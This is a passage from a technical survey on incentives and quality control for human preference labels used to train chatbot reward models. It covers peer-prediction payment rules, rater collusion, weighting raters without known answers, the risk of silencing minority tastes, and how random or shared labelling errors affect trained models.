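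Shnayder and colleagues close this loophole with the correlated agreement mechanism. It treats two labels as matching whenever they occur together more often than they would by chance, then subtracts matches on unrelated comparisons as before. Honest raters now earn the sum of all the positive entries, which is 0.20. The developer needs to know only which entries are positive, and can estimate this from the labels, using one half of the comparisons to set the scoring for the other half. With two labels, the mechanism is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

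Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee informed truthfulness. Nobody can earn more than honest raters, and raters who don't read the answers earn less. But other ways of reporting may pay as well as honesty. In the example, raters who merge the two labels for A still earn 0.20, so they have no financial reason to report how strong their preference is.

The loophole is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 marks that students gave one another on 104 questions in online courses. The simpler rule was safe from this kind of merging on only about a third of the questions with three possible marks, and on none with more. The correlated agreement mechanism gave students a reason to distinguish all the marks on roughly half of the 104 questions.

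### What the rules assume

To conclude that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would make raters of chatbot answers careful, a developer has to accept four premises.

The comparisons must be similar enough that raters have to read them to tell them apart. A batch that is half code and half stories doesn't meet this condition. If all raters say A for code and B for stories, they always match on shared comparisons and match half the time on unrelated ones. They earn 0.50, more than three times as much as careful raters. The developer can prevent this by taking the unrelated comparisons from the same subject, but raters could still use other visible differences in the same way.

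The rule also works only if raters form their opinions independently, because it pays them for agreeing even when they make the same mistake. A rater who noticed the dead links in answers that Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred would have lost points for disagreeing with them. Raters who all copied the same chatbot would also score highly.

Raters must also not collude. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters don't know whose labels the developer will compare with theirs. Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until all the labels are in to choose whom to compare each rater with, and asking an outside expert to look into suspicious patterns. This makes it harder for two friends to coordinate their labels, but members of a large chat group can all agree to choose the longer answer without knowing who will be matched with whom.

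Finally, the payment has to make careful reading worth a rater's time. If reading carefully takes an extra $1 worth of time per comparison, a point must be worth at least $6.61 (1/0.1512). A careful rater would then lose $6.61 on about 17% of comparisons through bad luck. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that adding one point to every payment avoids losses, but a rater who flips a coin would then average $6.61 per comparison and a careful one $7.61. The scores are also so noisy that, by the same approximation as for audits, the developer would need roughly 230 comparisons to tell even a careful rater from one who flips a coin, far more than Nvidia's raters labelled on average.

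The developer might prefer to pay every rater a fixed fee and add a bonus for those whose score passes a threshold. That can break the guarantee of honesty, because the proofs assume that a rater's benefit rises in proportion to the score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules that also keep raters honest under other kinds of payment.

### When raters coordinate on something easy to see

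Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that the problem with code and stories is general. Anyone can see which answer is longer without reading either. If the longer answer appears on each side half the time and everyone chooses it, they earn 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. The theorem that nothing pays better than honesty assumes that raters' only information about each comparison is their careful opinion. Gao and colleagues prove that if raters can also see something that takes less effort to judge, no rule based only on their reports can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, unless the developer knows in advance how careful opinions are distributed.

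Gao and colleagues suggest checking a random share of the work against the judgment of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who marks some of the essays that students grade for one another. Gold questions are a check of this kind. The developer could add these checks to peer prediction, or drop peer prediction and pay a fixed amount for unchecked work. They compared how many checks each approach needs.

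Suppose a point is worth $20, careful reading costs the rater $1, and the evaluator is as accurate as a careful rater. With checks alone, scored by the same rule, a careful rater earns about $3 per check, and a rater who picks the longer answer earns nothing on average. Careful reading then covers its cost if the developer checks a third of the comparisons. If the developer also applies peer prediction to the unchecked work, raters who choose the longer answer earn $10 on each unchecked comparison, and careful raters do better only when the developer checks about 80%. Peer prediction makes things worse here because it pays raters for the coordination that the checks are meant to stop.

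Gao and colleagues show that, for every comparison rule they examined, combining the rule with checks takes at least as many checks as using checks alone. Checks alone also give a stronger guarantee, because they make careful, honest rating a dominant strategy, which means it pays best whatever the other raters do.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had already dismissed random checks as wasteful, but without proof, on the grounds that a developer can verify only a tiny fraction of the work. A third of all comparisons is certainly a lot to check, though the share falls if a point is worth more. Gao and colleagues also treat rewards as costing nothing, which suits grades or badges better than wages. In a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues, trusted evaluators check a few people, who then serve as the standard for others, and so on down the levels. Honesty is the scheme's only equilibrium, but everyone has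 to know which level they are on.

Shnayder and colleagues accept that raters could coordinate on an unintended signal. The theorem shows only that raters could gain by doing so, and they would still have to settle on the same signal. An obvious candidate is answer length, since choosing the longer answer saves effort even for a rater who has never heard of peer prediction.

### Evidence from real people

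According to Gao and colleagues, three studies found that people reported truthfully under rules of this kind, and a fourth, from 2014, found that they colluded on uninformative answers. One of the first three studies offered many possible answers, and Shnayder and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to coordinate, so raters making a comparison with only two possible answers would find it easy.

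Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment on predicting other workers' answers suggests that people try harder when they expect to be compared with their peers. So does Ho and colleagues' experiment with a proofreading bonus that depended on what other workers found. But both experiments used tasks with correct answers, and neither tested the subtraction that is supposed to make uninformative answers unprofitable.

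*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes a more direct test. People said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. The truth serum heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the truth serum discourages exaggeration, but it doesn't show how the method would affect people choosing between two chatbot answers.

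As an example of checks that don't use peer prediction, Gao and colleagues cite a system that graded students on their marking over three years of a large class, and say it worked well.

### Rules for preference labels

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) design a rule for scoring comparisons and name RLHF as one of its uses. Each rater judges a single pair, and the developer scores the label against other raters' labels on related pairs. The rule doesn't require comparisons from different prompts to be alike.

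The idea relies on preferences being roughly consistent. Suppose X, Y and Z are answers to the same prompt, and 80% of people prefer X to Y. If Z lies halfway between them on the Bradley–Terry scale, it will beat Y about 67% of the time and X about 33% of the time. A rater who says X is better than Y earns a point if one other rater prefers Z to Y and loses a point if a second prefers Z to X. This averages about 0.33 points, while saying Y is better averages about −0.33. If every rater always picks the first answer shown, the bonus and the penalty cancel out.

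Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium and pays the most among equilibria in which all raters follow the same strategy. Their experiments on two real-world datasets support the theory. But a payment rule can score a dataset sensibly without making future raters more careful. To find out whether it makes them more careful, a developer would have to pay people by the rule.

Written reasons are harder to score because two raters almost never write the same sentence. Shnayder and colleagues left the students' optional comments out of their analysis. In principle, a developer could apply Miller and colleagues' rule to the short justifications that Nvidia collected, using a language model to estimate how well one rater's reason predicts another's. But a rater could then earn more by writing predictable reasons than by noticing something the others missed.

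### Whether minority tastes cost a rater money

In all these examples except the wine, one answer is really better and raters disagree only by mistake. When raters' tastes differ, a sincere rater can lose money under most of the rules. Suppose the majority chooses A half of the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the careful rater described earlier, who always sides with a 20% minority, earns 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The same rater would earn 0 by flipping a coin and 0.30 by pretending to share the majority's taste.

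The proofs don't prevent this, because they assume that a rater's own opinion is their best evidence of what colleagues think. A rater who has spent years preferring unpopular answers knows that this assumption is wrong in their case. Miller and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem, which they compare to an employee telling the boss what the boss wants to hear. If raters have separate information about what colleagues will say, no scoring rule can draw out their own opinion without that information influencing it.

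The truth serum is better for raters with unusual tastes, but it doesn't guarantee equal pay. Those raters earn more than the majority when others underestimate how many of them there are, and less when others overestimate it. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the long answer about necklaces. If the average prediction was 25%, each rater who prefers the long answer earns ln(0.30/0.25), or 0.18, and each rater who prefers the short one earns −0.07. If the average prediction was 40%, they earn −0.29 and 0.15 respectively.

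Miller and colleagues' own remedy is to learn each rater's tastes from their past ratings. Once the developer knows that a rater usually prefers what others reject, an honest label from that rater predicts that other raters will disagree. That rater then scores −0.50 on average, the same as a rater who always sides with the majority. But a saboteur who reverses every label would earn the same pay.

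## Flagging raters and answers that diverge from the consensus

A developer who pays every rater a fixed fee can still compare the raters' labels afterwards to decide which answer to record as better and which raters to stop trusting. The developer then uses the consensus in place of a known answer.

The simplest consensus is a majority vote. If three raters each have an 80% chance of picking the better answer, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such raters, this rises to 94.2%. But a majority vote gives every rater equal weight. If one rater is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker raters.

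### Giving each rater a weight

It is better still to count the weaker raters for what they are worth. If a rater is right with probability q, the best weight for their vote is the natural logarithm of the odds that they are right:

weight = ln(q / (1 − q))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Suppose one strong rater picks answer A and two of the weaker raters pick B. A leads by 2.20 − 0.81 = 1.39, which means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance that A is the better answer. It would take six of the weaker raters to outvote the strong one.

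A rater who flips a coin gets a weight of 0, so their labels have no effect. A rater who is right 10% of the time gets a weight of −2.20, so their vote for A counts as a vote for B. Such a rater may have confused the two ends of the rating scale. Once the developer recognises the reversal, the rater's labels are as informative as those of someone who is right 90% of the time.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

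To use these weights, the developer needs to know how often each rater is right, which seems to require knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for errors in patients' medical records. The documentation of the statistical software Stan points out that the same model can assess diagnostic tests, with each rater in the place of a test. For comparisons, the procedure would go as follows:

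1. Guess which answer is better in each comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and work out each rater's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to weigh the labels, and recalculate the probability that each answer is better.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now counting each comparison according to these probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl judge the same 100 comparisons. They all agree on 34. Ana disagrees with the other two on 18, Ben on 24 and Carl on 24. Ana therefore sided with the majority 82 times, and Ben and Carl 76 times each. If we give each rater a single accuracy, these rates produce a weight of 1.52 for Ana and 1.15 for each of the others. When Ana disagrees with both, her weight is still less than their combined 2.31, and the method gives her a 31% chance of being right.

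In the next round, Ben and Carl no longer get full credit for outvoting Ana. Their estimated accuracy falls to 70% and hers to 78%, while the estimated chance that she is right when they both disagree with her rises to 41%. That chance passes 50% in the sixth round. The accuracy estimates eventually settle at 90% for Ana and 60% for each of the others, and the method accepts Ana's lone labels with 80% confidence. The evidence for this was in the original labels, where Ben and Carl each agreed with Ana on 58 comparisons but with each other on only 52, which makes sense if she is usually right and they are often guessing. The method typically takes many rounds, and Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

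The full model gives each rater a separate error rate for each combination of true answer and chosen label, so it can represent someone who avoids commitment by calling a comparison a tie even when one answer is clearly better.

The labels would fit equally well if the raters were mostly wrong, with Ana right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Starting from a majority vote leads the procedure to the explanation in which raters are mostly right. If most of them were wrong, it would reach the wrong explanation with equal confidence.

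### Two ways to describe a careless rater

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, use a simpler model. It assumes that on each item a rater either tries and gives the correct label, or doesn't try and picks a label by habit. The model estimates how often each rater tries and what their habit is. How often a rater tries resembles the careful share η, except that in MACE careful raters never disagree. The habit can favour one label, so MACE can recognise a rater who always clicks the left answer. If the developer records each choice as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "left" or "right", MACE could in principle also recognise a rater who always clicks the longer answer.

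Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three sets of language questions that Mechanical Turk workers had answered and experts had checked. With suitable starting assumptions, its estimates of workers' trustworthiness correlated with their true accuracy at 0.90 or higher, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a worker's average agreement with other workers. MACE had a smaller advantage in identifying correct answers. It got 93% right on one set and 94% on another, against 90% and 93% for a majority vote, and the two methods tied at 99% on the third.

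Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose labels don't depend on the truth. Let α be the probability that a rater chooses A when A is better, and β the probability that they choose B when B is better. The spammer score is

S = (α + β − 1)²

Despite its name, a score near 0 marks a spammer and a score of 1 marks a perfect rater.

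| Rater | α | β | Weight of their vote | Spammer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.64 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.64 |

If A is better in 70% of comparisons, a rater who always picks A is right 70% of the time, yet their labels contain no information. The spammer score detects this, unlike a simple count of correct labels.

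Raykar and Yu built the score into an algorithm that repeatedly removes likely spammers and estimates the answers again. Its clearest success was on a test in which 39 people each identified the bird in the same 108 pictures. A majority vote got 76% right, Dawid and Skene's method 90%, and the new algorithm 91% after removing 11 people. But in simulations where each rater labelled only a few items, all three methods recovered the answers about equally well. Preference datasets usually resemble those simulations more than the bird test, because each comparison gets only a handful of labels.

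### Why the consensus deserves trust, and when it doesn't

The argument for these methods has three premises: each comparison has one better answer, raters make mistakes independently, and raters are on average right more often than chance. If all three hold, adding raters brings the weighted vote closer to the truth, and a rater who often disagrees with the vote is probably careless or confused. The premises are at least plausible when raters label photographs of birds, but each can fail when they report preferences.

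Many comparisons have no single better answer. If 70% of people prefer the short answer about necklaces and 30% prefer the long one, neither group is wrong, but the methods will record the 30% as errors. A careful rater who agrees with the consensus on only 20% of comparisons would get a weight of −1.39, so their sincere vote for the long answer would count as evidence for the short one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's model to preference labels in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each comparison has a hidden "true preference", though they say they don't mean to impose one objectively correct answer. Their calculation still imposes one, because it defines a rater's reliability as the rate at which they match that preference.

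Raters often make the same mistakes. If Ben and Carl both always picked the longer answer, they would agree on all 100 comparisons. Both would then get perfect scores under this method, and Ana's score would depend on how often she preferred the longer answer. The next section covers errors that raters share.

Raters who do well overall can also be worse than chance on one kind of comparison. Suppose most raters prefer the tidier of two programs and only a specialist notices that the tidier one crashes. The specialist will disagree with everyone else on the comparisons where their knowledge matters, and each of those labels will lower their estimated reliability. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites a similar case from research on hate speech. When the people a statement targets are a minority of the raters, the majority may be systematically wrong about it.

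### A doubtful label, a doubtful rater or a disputed comparison

When one rater disagrees with two others, the rater may have made a one-time mistake, the rater may be unreliable in general, or careful raters may disagree about that comparison. The developer can't tell which from that comparison alone.

Even when raters are equally good, dissent is weak evidence of a mistake. If three raters are each right 80% of the time, a lone dissenter is right in one case out of five. The developer could ask for more labels before discarding anything. The developer has to judge the rater by their other labels, and the comparison by how other reliable raters split on it. Dawid and Skene's method helps little with judging the comparison, because it doesn't measure how hard each one is. A rater who gets many close comparisons can therefore look careless. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*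 (2026) describes an alternative called GLAD, which estimates one ability for each rater and one difficulty for each item. But unlike Dawid and Skene's method, GLAD assumes that a rater is equally likely to err in either direction.

Accusing a rater is riskier than doubting a label, because most raters may be honest. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 raters who label 30 comparisons each, and flags everyone who matches the consensus on 18 or fewer. In this example, careful raters with common tastes match the consensus 80% of the time, careful raters with unusual tastes 60%, and raters who flip a coin 50%.

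| Type of rater | Number | Chance of a flag | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, common tastes | 850 | 1% | 8 |
| Careful, unusual tastes | 100 | 57% | 57 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 90% | 45 |

The rule catches nine out of ten careless raters, but 65 of the 110 people it flags are careful and sincere. If the developer dismisses all 110, raters with unusual tastes fall from 10% of the workforce to about 5%.

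The same rule would flag the right people much more often if more raters were careless. If 30% of raters guessed at random, about 85% of those flagged would in fact be guessing. Even with an accurate test, a developer can't tell how likely a flagged rater is to be careless without knowing roughly how common carelessness is.

### How developers filter labels in practice

Nvidia filters labels and comparisons without judging the raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier dataset than the one with 6,400 raters. In both, three to five people judged each comparison on a scale from −3 to 3, and the team averaged the three closest labels. For the earlier dataset, it dropped the 10% of comparisons where these three labels spanned more than two points. For example, the three closest labels among −3, −1, 2 and 3 are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points.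 It then excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero, such as a comparison with labels of −1, −1 and 1.

A version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily rose from 0.489 in the raw labels to 0.843 after the first filter and 0.878 after the second. The researchers take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but deleting the labels that disagree necessarily raises agreement. Hovy and colleagues make the same criticism of removing the raters who agree least with others. Each removal improves the score, so the developer has no basis for stopping until only one rater is left.

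The filter can also hide real disagreement among raters. If five raters give 3, 3, 2, −3 and −3, the rule keeps the first three ratings and records that the second answer is much better. The training data then don't show that two of the five raters strongly preferred the first answer.

Huang and colleagues instead kept all the labels and weighted raters by reliability. On MultiPref, which has 227 raters, the average reliability was 0.646, where 1 would mean always matching the inferred preference. Most of the lowest-scoring raters had labelled very few comparisons, so a developer who dismissed them would mainly have lost newcomers. The method also classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote, and excluded those ties from training.

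The researchers then trained language models on the result and used other language models to judge the answers. On one test, a model trained with direct preference optimisation on ordinary labels won 43.7% of its contests against a fixed opponent. The new method raised this to 46.6%. Dropping the labels that raters felt least confident about instead raised it to 45.2%, so about half of the gain didn't require estimating anyone's reliability. With a different starting model, the new method scored slightly lower on the same test than training on ordinary labels did.

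Huang and colleagues' other dataset, from Nvidia, doesn't identify the raters, so they treated all the labels in the same list position as if they came from one rater. Results mostly improved here too, which they attribute to systematic differences between the positions. But if the method helps even without information about who gave which label, the improvement is poor evidence that it can identify reliable raters.

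### Users whose labels nobody checks

When ordinary users choose between two answers, the developer can't easily add gold questions or repeats, because the users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025) suggest in *Users as Annotators* that the two answers be generated by models of different strength. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often than careless ones.

Their formula is the earlier one for the careful share, with p replaced by μ, the stronger model's win rate among careful people. For example, if μ is 0.74, a user who considers half of the comparisons chooses the stronger model 62% of the time. A Dawid-Skene-style algorithm estimates how η varies among users, then estimates each user's η from their record.

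Users' choices alone can't determine both μ and η, just as labels alone can't separate disagreement from carelessness. Cai and Li therefore propose estimating μ by having experts judge a few dozen comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points. An error that large could badly distort the estimates of η, but it wouldn't much affect the ranking of users who have labelled equally often.

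The method was tested on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. Removing the 20% of users with the lowest estimated η raised the trained model's win rate over the untrained one by between one and six points in each of four settings. Filtering did not help when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users alike chose each side half the time.

The simulated users had no individual tastes, since they all followed the same reward model when careful. A real user who reads everything but likes the weaker model's shorter answers might choose the stronger model only half the time, and the method would remove them as careless. Cai and Li acknowledge that people may read less carefully when answers are long, and that someone who asks mainly about code may see a different gap between the models than someone who asks about writing.

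### Timing and patterns of clicks

A developer can also look for signs of carelessness that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The two answers about necklaces contain 409 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 100 seconds to read them, so a label submitted after five seconds is suspicious. But a single short time is weak evidence of carelessness, because a glance is enough if one answer is gibberish. A long time is even weaker evidence of care, since the rater may have left the page open while doing something else.

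A rater's habits, such as favoring the answer on one side, show up across many labels. If the developer randomly assigns each answer to the left or right, a careful rater should choose each side about equally often. Whatever their tastes, such a rater has about a one in 2,500 chance of picking the same side at least 18 times out of 20. Among 6,400 careful raters, two or three would still do so by chance.

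In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that raters may have favoured whatever they read last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second answers. Randomly assigning answers to positions matters because it guards against this second possibility. Until the developer has ruled that possibility out, a small preference for one side isn't a reason to flag a rater.

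### Whether filtering silences minorities

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that agreement statistics are biased against people who see things differently, because a project can raise its agreement score by removing them. It also argues that the remaining agreement should not be treated as proof of quality. The table of flagged raters shows how a project could remove such people without anyone intending it.

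The harm extends beyond a small group with consistently odd tastes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications. A model that follows the majority will suit the 40% badly, and it will suit those who are also in the minority on formality and level of detail even worse. If 40% of people were in the minority on each of these three questions, independently, 78% would be in the minority on at least one.

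One remedy is to keep every rating. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers, then trained models on the ratings. Training on all the ratings reduced the models' toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes.

Some of this difference may come from the amount of data. The researchers had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, so taking a majority vote on each answer left at most a third as many labels. Lower toxicity also doesn't mean fair representation. But the result does show that even a developer who cares only about the finished model can end up with a worse one by discarding dissenting labels.

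Soft labels preserve disagreement between raters in the training target. A comparison that splits raters 70 to 30 enters training as 70% and 30%, not as a win for one side. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested this on judgements of sexism in Arabic comments. Some models trained on soft labels matched the raters better on disputed comments but worse on unanimous ones, and predicted more disagreement than there was. Their predictions seem to have shifted towards the middle of the scale in general, without the models learning which comments people disagree about.

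Another approach is to model individual raters or groups. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) derived rules from the safety judgements of different demographic groups. For most groups, it found rules that identified items the group considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. A developer could add these rules to the majority's, but they can only make a verdict stricter, so they can't help a group that finds the majority too cautious.

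*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual raters are more accurate for people who agree with others. Having more labels from a person was not significantly associated with better predictions. These models are therefore least accurate for the raters whom a majority vote overlooks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends at least preserving those raters' labels, as courts record dissenting opinions while enforcing the majority's ruling. Later developers can then use the data differently.

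A developer can also investigate raters before removing them. Raykar and Yu ranked 33 volunteers who had judged the tone of Irish economic news, and gave a low rank to one whom the organisers called a "quirky annotator". The organisers recalled that he had debated the meaning of the question at length and changed his approach at least once. He was thinking about the question, even if his labels were inconsistent, so clearer instructions might have helped more than dismissing him.

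Gold questions are useful at this stage because a rater with unusual tastes should still get them right. Suppose the developer gives ten to each of the 110 flagged raters and dismisses only those who get fewer than eight right. If careful raters answer 95% of gold questions correctly, the developer would dismiss about 43 of the 45 coin-flippers and, on average, one of the 65 honest raters. This takes 1,100 gold questions, compared with 10,000 to test the whole workforce. About seven careless raters would remain, including the five who were never flagged.

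## Random errors, shared errors and what each does to the trained model

Some bad labels will stay in the training data however carefully a developer filters raters. Good raters still sometimes skip a comparison, and a developer who relies on the consensus can't catch a mistake that most raters make. The damage to the model depends both on how many labels are wrong and on whether the mistakes are random or all point the same way.

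### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that add up

Suppose 80% of careful people prefer answer A, but the raters judge carefully on only 60% of comparisons (η = 0.6) and flip a coin on the rest. Half of those flips match the answer the rater would have chosen with care, so the effect is the same as reversing 20% of careful labels at random. A then gets 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap between its scores for the two answers settles at ln(68/32), or 0.75, which is about 54% of the 1.39 that careful labels would give.

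More labels can make up for this kind of error. The developer needs nearly four times as many labels from these raters as from fully careful ones to be equally sure that A is ahead.

Now suppose that raters pick the longer answer whenever they skip a comparison, and that 80% of careful people prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer gets only 48% of the labels (0.6 × 0.8), so the reward model learns to score the longer answer higher. With 100 labels, the shorter answer would still win a majority about three times in ten by chance. With 10,000 labels, it would almost never win, so collecting more data only makes the developer more confident that the longer answer is better.

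| Careful share η | Equivalent share of flipped labels | Labels for the better answer, if skips are random | Score gap left | Labels for the better answer, if skips go to the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 74% | 75% | 64% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 68% | 54% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 62% | 35% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 56% | 17% | 16% |

Close comparisons reverse most easily. If careful raters prefer the shorter answer by 60 to 40, the longer one wins when raters pick it without reading in more than one comparison in six. Raters who read every word can produce the same result if they share a bias towards length.

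Smaller score gaps change the model less, even when the order of the answers stays the same, because the reinforcement learning stage weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. The developer can weaken the penalty to compensate, but only roughly, because the gaps don't all shrink by the same proportion. At η = 0.6, a preference shared by 95% of people keeps 41% of its gap, while one shared by 55% keeps 60%.

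### What wrong labels do in experiments

Researchers need to know which labels are right to measure the effect of wrong ones. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's preferences as correct. They used a much smaller language model to write pairs of summaries and chatbot answers, then labelled the pairs with a chosen share of errors. They trained the small model on these labels by direct preference optimisation and counted how often the large reward model preferred the small model's new answers to its old ones.

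When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, which is the error rate expected from raters who consider one comparison in ten and guess on the rest. At 50%, training made the model worse.

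Gao and colleagues tried three patterns of error: flips spread evenly over all comparisons, mistakes concentrated on close comparisons, and the mistakes of an inaccurate reward model. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm, so they conclude that the harm depends on the rate of error rather than the type. But none of the patterns favoured a particular quality such as length, so the conclusion doesn't extend to shared errors.

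Moderate random error also did limited harm in newer experiments. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones, like those a careless rater might give. With 25% of labels random, the reward model averaged 80.4% on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. The average fell to 75.7% with half the labels random and to 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them random.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped up to half of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The average gap between the two answers' scores halved at 16% flipped labels for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and at 33% for one with 2 billion. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts halving at 22% for comparisons on which careful people split 80 to 20, so both results are plausible.

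Developers could easily miss this loss. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test comparisons by only 0.9 points, because accuracy depends on which answer scores higher and not on the size of the gap. Wu also used each reward model to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The one trained with half of its labels flipped chose no better than chance, as scored by the model trained on the original labels. A developer who watched only the flipped-label model's own scores would still have seen them rise steadily as it chose from more answers, because the highest of 64 random scores is usually higher than the highest of four.

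One of Wu's results seems to contradict Gao and colleagues. Flipping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward models had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. A likely explanation is that Gao and colleagues made the labels on close comparisons close to random, so the model could learn almost nothing from them, whereas Wu reversed every one, so the model learned the wrong preferences.

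Errors may also do less harm in people's ratings than in rewards that a program checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of error for training on such rewards, with measurable losses at error rates of 20–30%. But the papers may differ only in emphasis, since Gao and colleagues also saw some loss at those rates.

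### Repairs for random errors

Label smoothing is the simplest repair. Developers normally train the reward model as if the chosen answer were certainly better. With smoothing, they set this probability at, say, 90%, so that a single label can't make the model extremely confident. Smoothing doesn't recover the true preference, and in the example where A gets 68% of the labels, it lowers the target to 64% (0.9 × 0.68 + 0.1 × 0.32), further from the true 80%.

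A noise-corrected loss tries to undo the errors. If the developer knows that 20% of labels were flipped at random, they can look for the true preference p that would produce the labels they see:

0.68 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), so p = 0.80

This gives an exact answer if the flip rate is right. A developer who thought the rate was 30% would conclude from the same labels that 95% of people prefer A. The basic version also assumes one rate for every comparison, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement than clear ones.

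Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't require a known flip rate. Their method, R3M, adds an adjustment δ to each comparison, so that the reward model predicts the recorded choice with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(gap + δ)))

Here the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Training penalises each adjustment δ by λ times its size, so most stay at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the scores, a large δ can account for it, so the scores change less. R3M's formulas imply that no label can push on the score gap with a force greater than λ. For example, if the model gives A a probability of 80% and the label favours B, the label pushes with a force of 0.8 without R3M and 0.3 with R3M when λ is 0.3.

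The next table applies these repairs to the two earlier examples. In both, 80% of careful people prefer the better answer.

| Repair | Estimate with random errors (68% of labels) | Estimate when skips go to the longer answer (48% of labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 48% |
| Label smoothing at 90% | 64% | 48% |
| Correction for 20% random flips | 80% | 47% |
| R3M with λ = 0.3 | 86% | 28% |

None of the repairs restores the right order in the last column, and two of them make the mistake worse. A correction for random flips assumes that the answer with more labels is better, which would be true if fewer than half of the labels were flipped. R3M treats surprising labels as outliers, but when most raters favour the longer answer, the surprising labels come from the raters who noticed that the shorter one was better. R3M can also exaggerate the majority's share when raters honestly disagree.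 If careful raters split 80 to 20, R3M with this λ would raise the 80% to about 93%.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true scores if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. That could be true when a few raters are confused, but not when the whole workforce skips 40% of its work. On dialogue, a model trained with R3M won 64.1% of comparisons with the model it started from, while one trained with ordinary direct preference optimisation won 59.9%. On summaries, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. Another language model judged 800 answers per task, so differences of a few points could be partly due to chance.

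R3M marked only 1.2% of the dialogue labels in HH-RLHF as outliers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the labels in that dataset are noisy. The two methods evidently count different things, and much of the 39% could be honest disagreement.

A developer can also delete doubtful comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that keeping only comparisons with confidence above 80% improved the trained model when errors were concentrated on close comparisons, although it removed over half of the data. It didn't help when flipped labels were spread evenly across comparisons. Their filter got its confidence from the same reward model that defined the right answers, so a real developer's filter would probably do worse.

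### Checking labels against something other than opinion

Correcting a shared error requires information that doesn't contain the error. *CleanRM* (2026) combines a large set of noisy labels with a few clean ones. This could in principle correct a bias towards length, but only if the people who provide the clean labels don't have the same bias.

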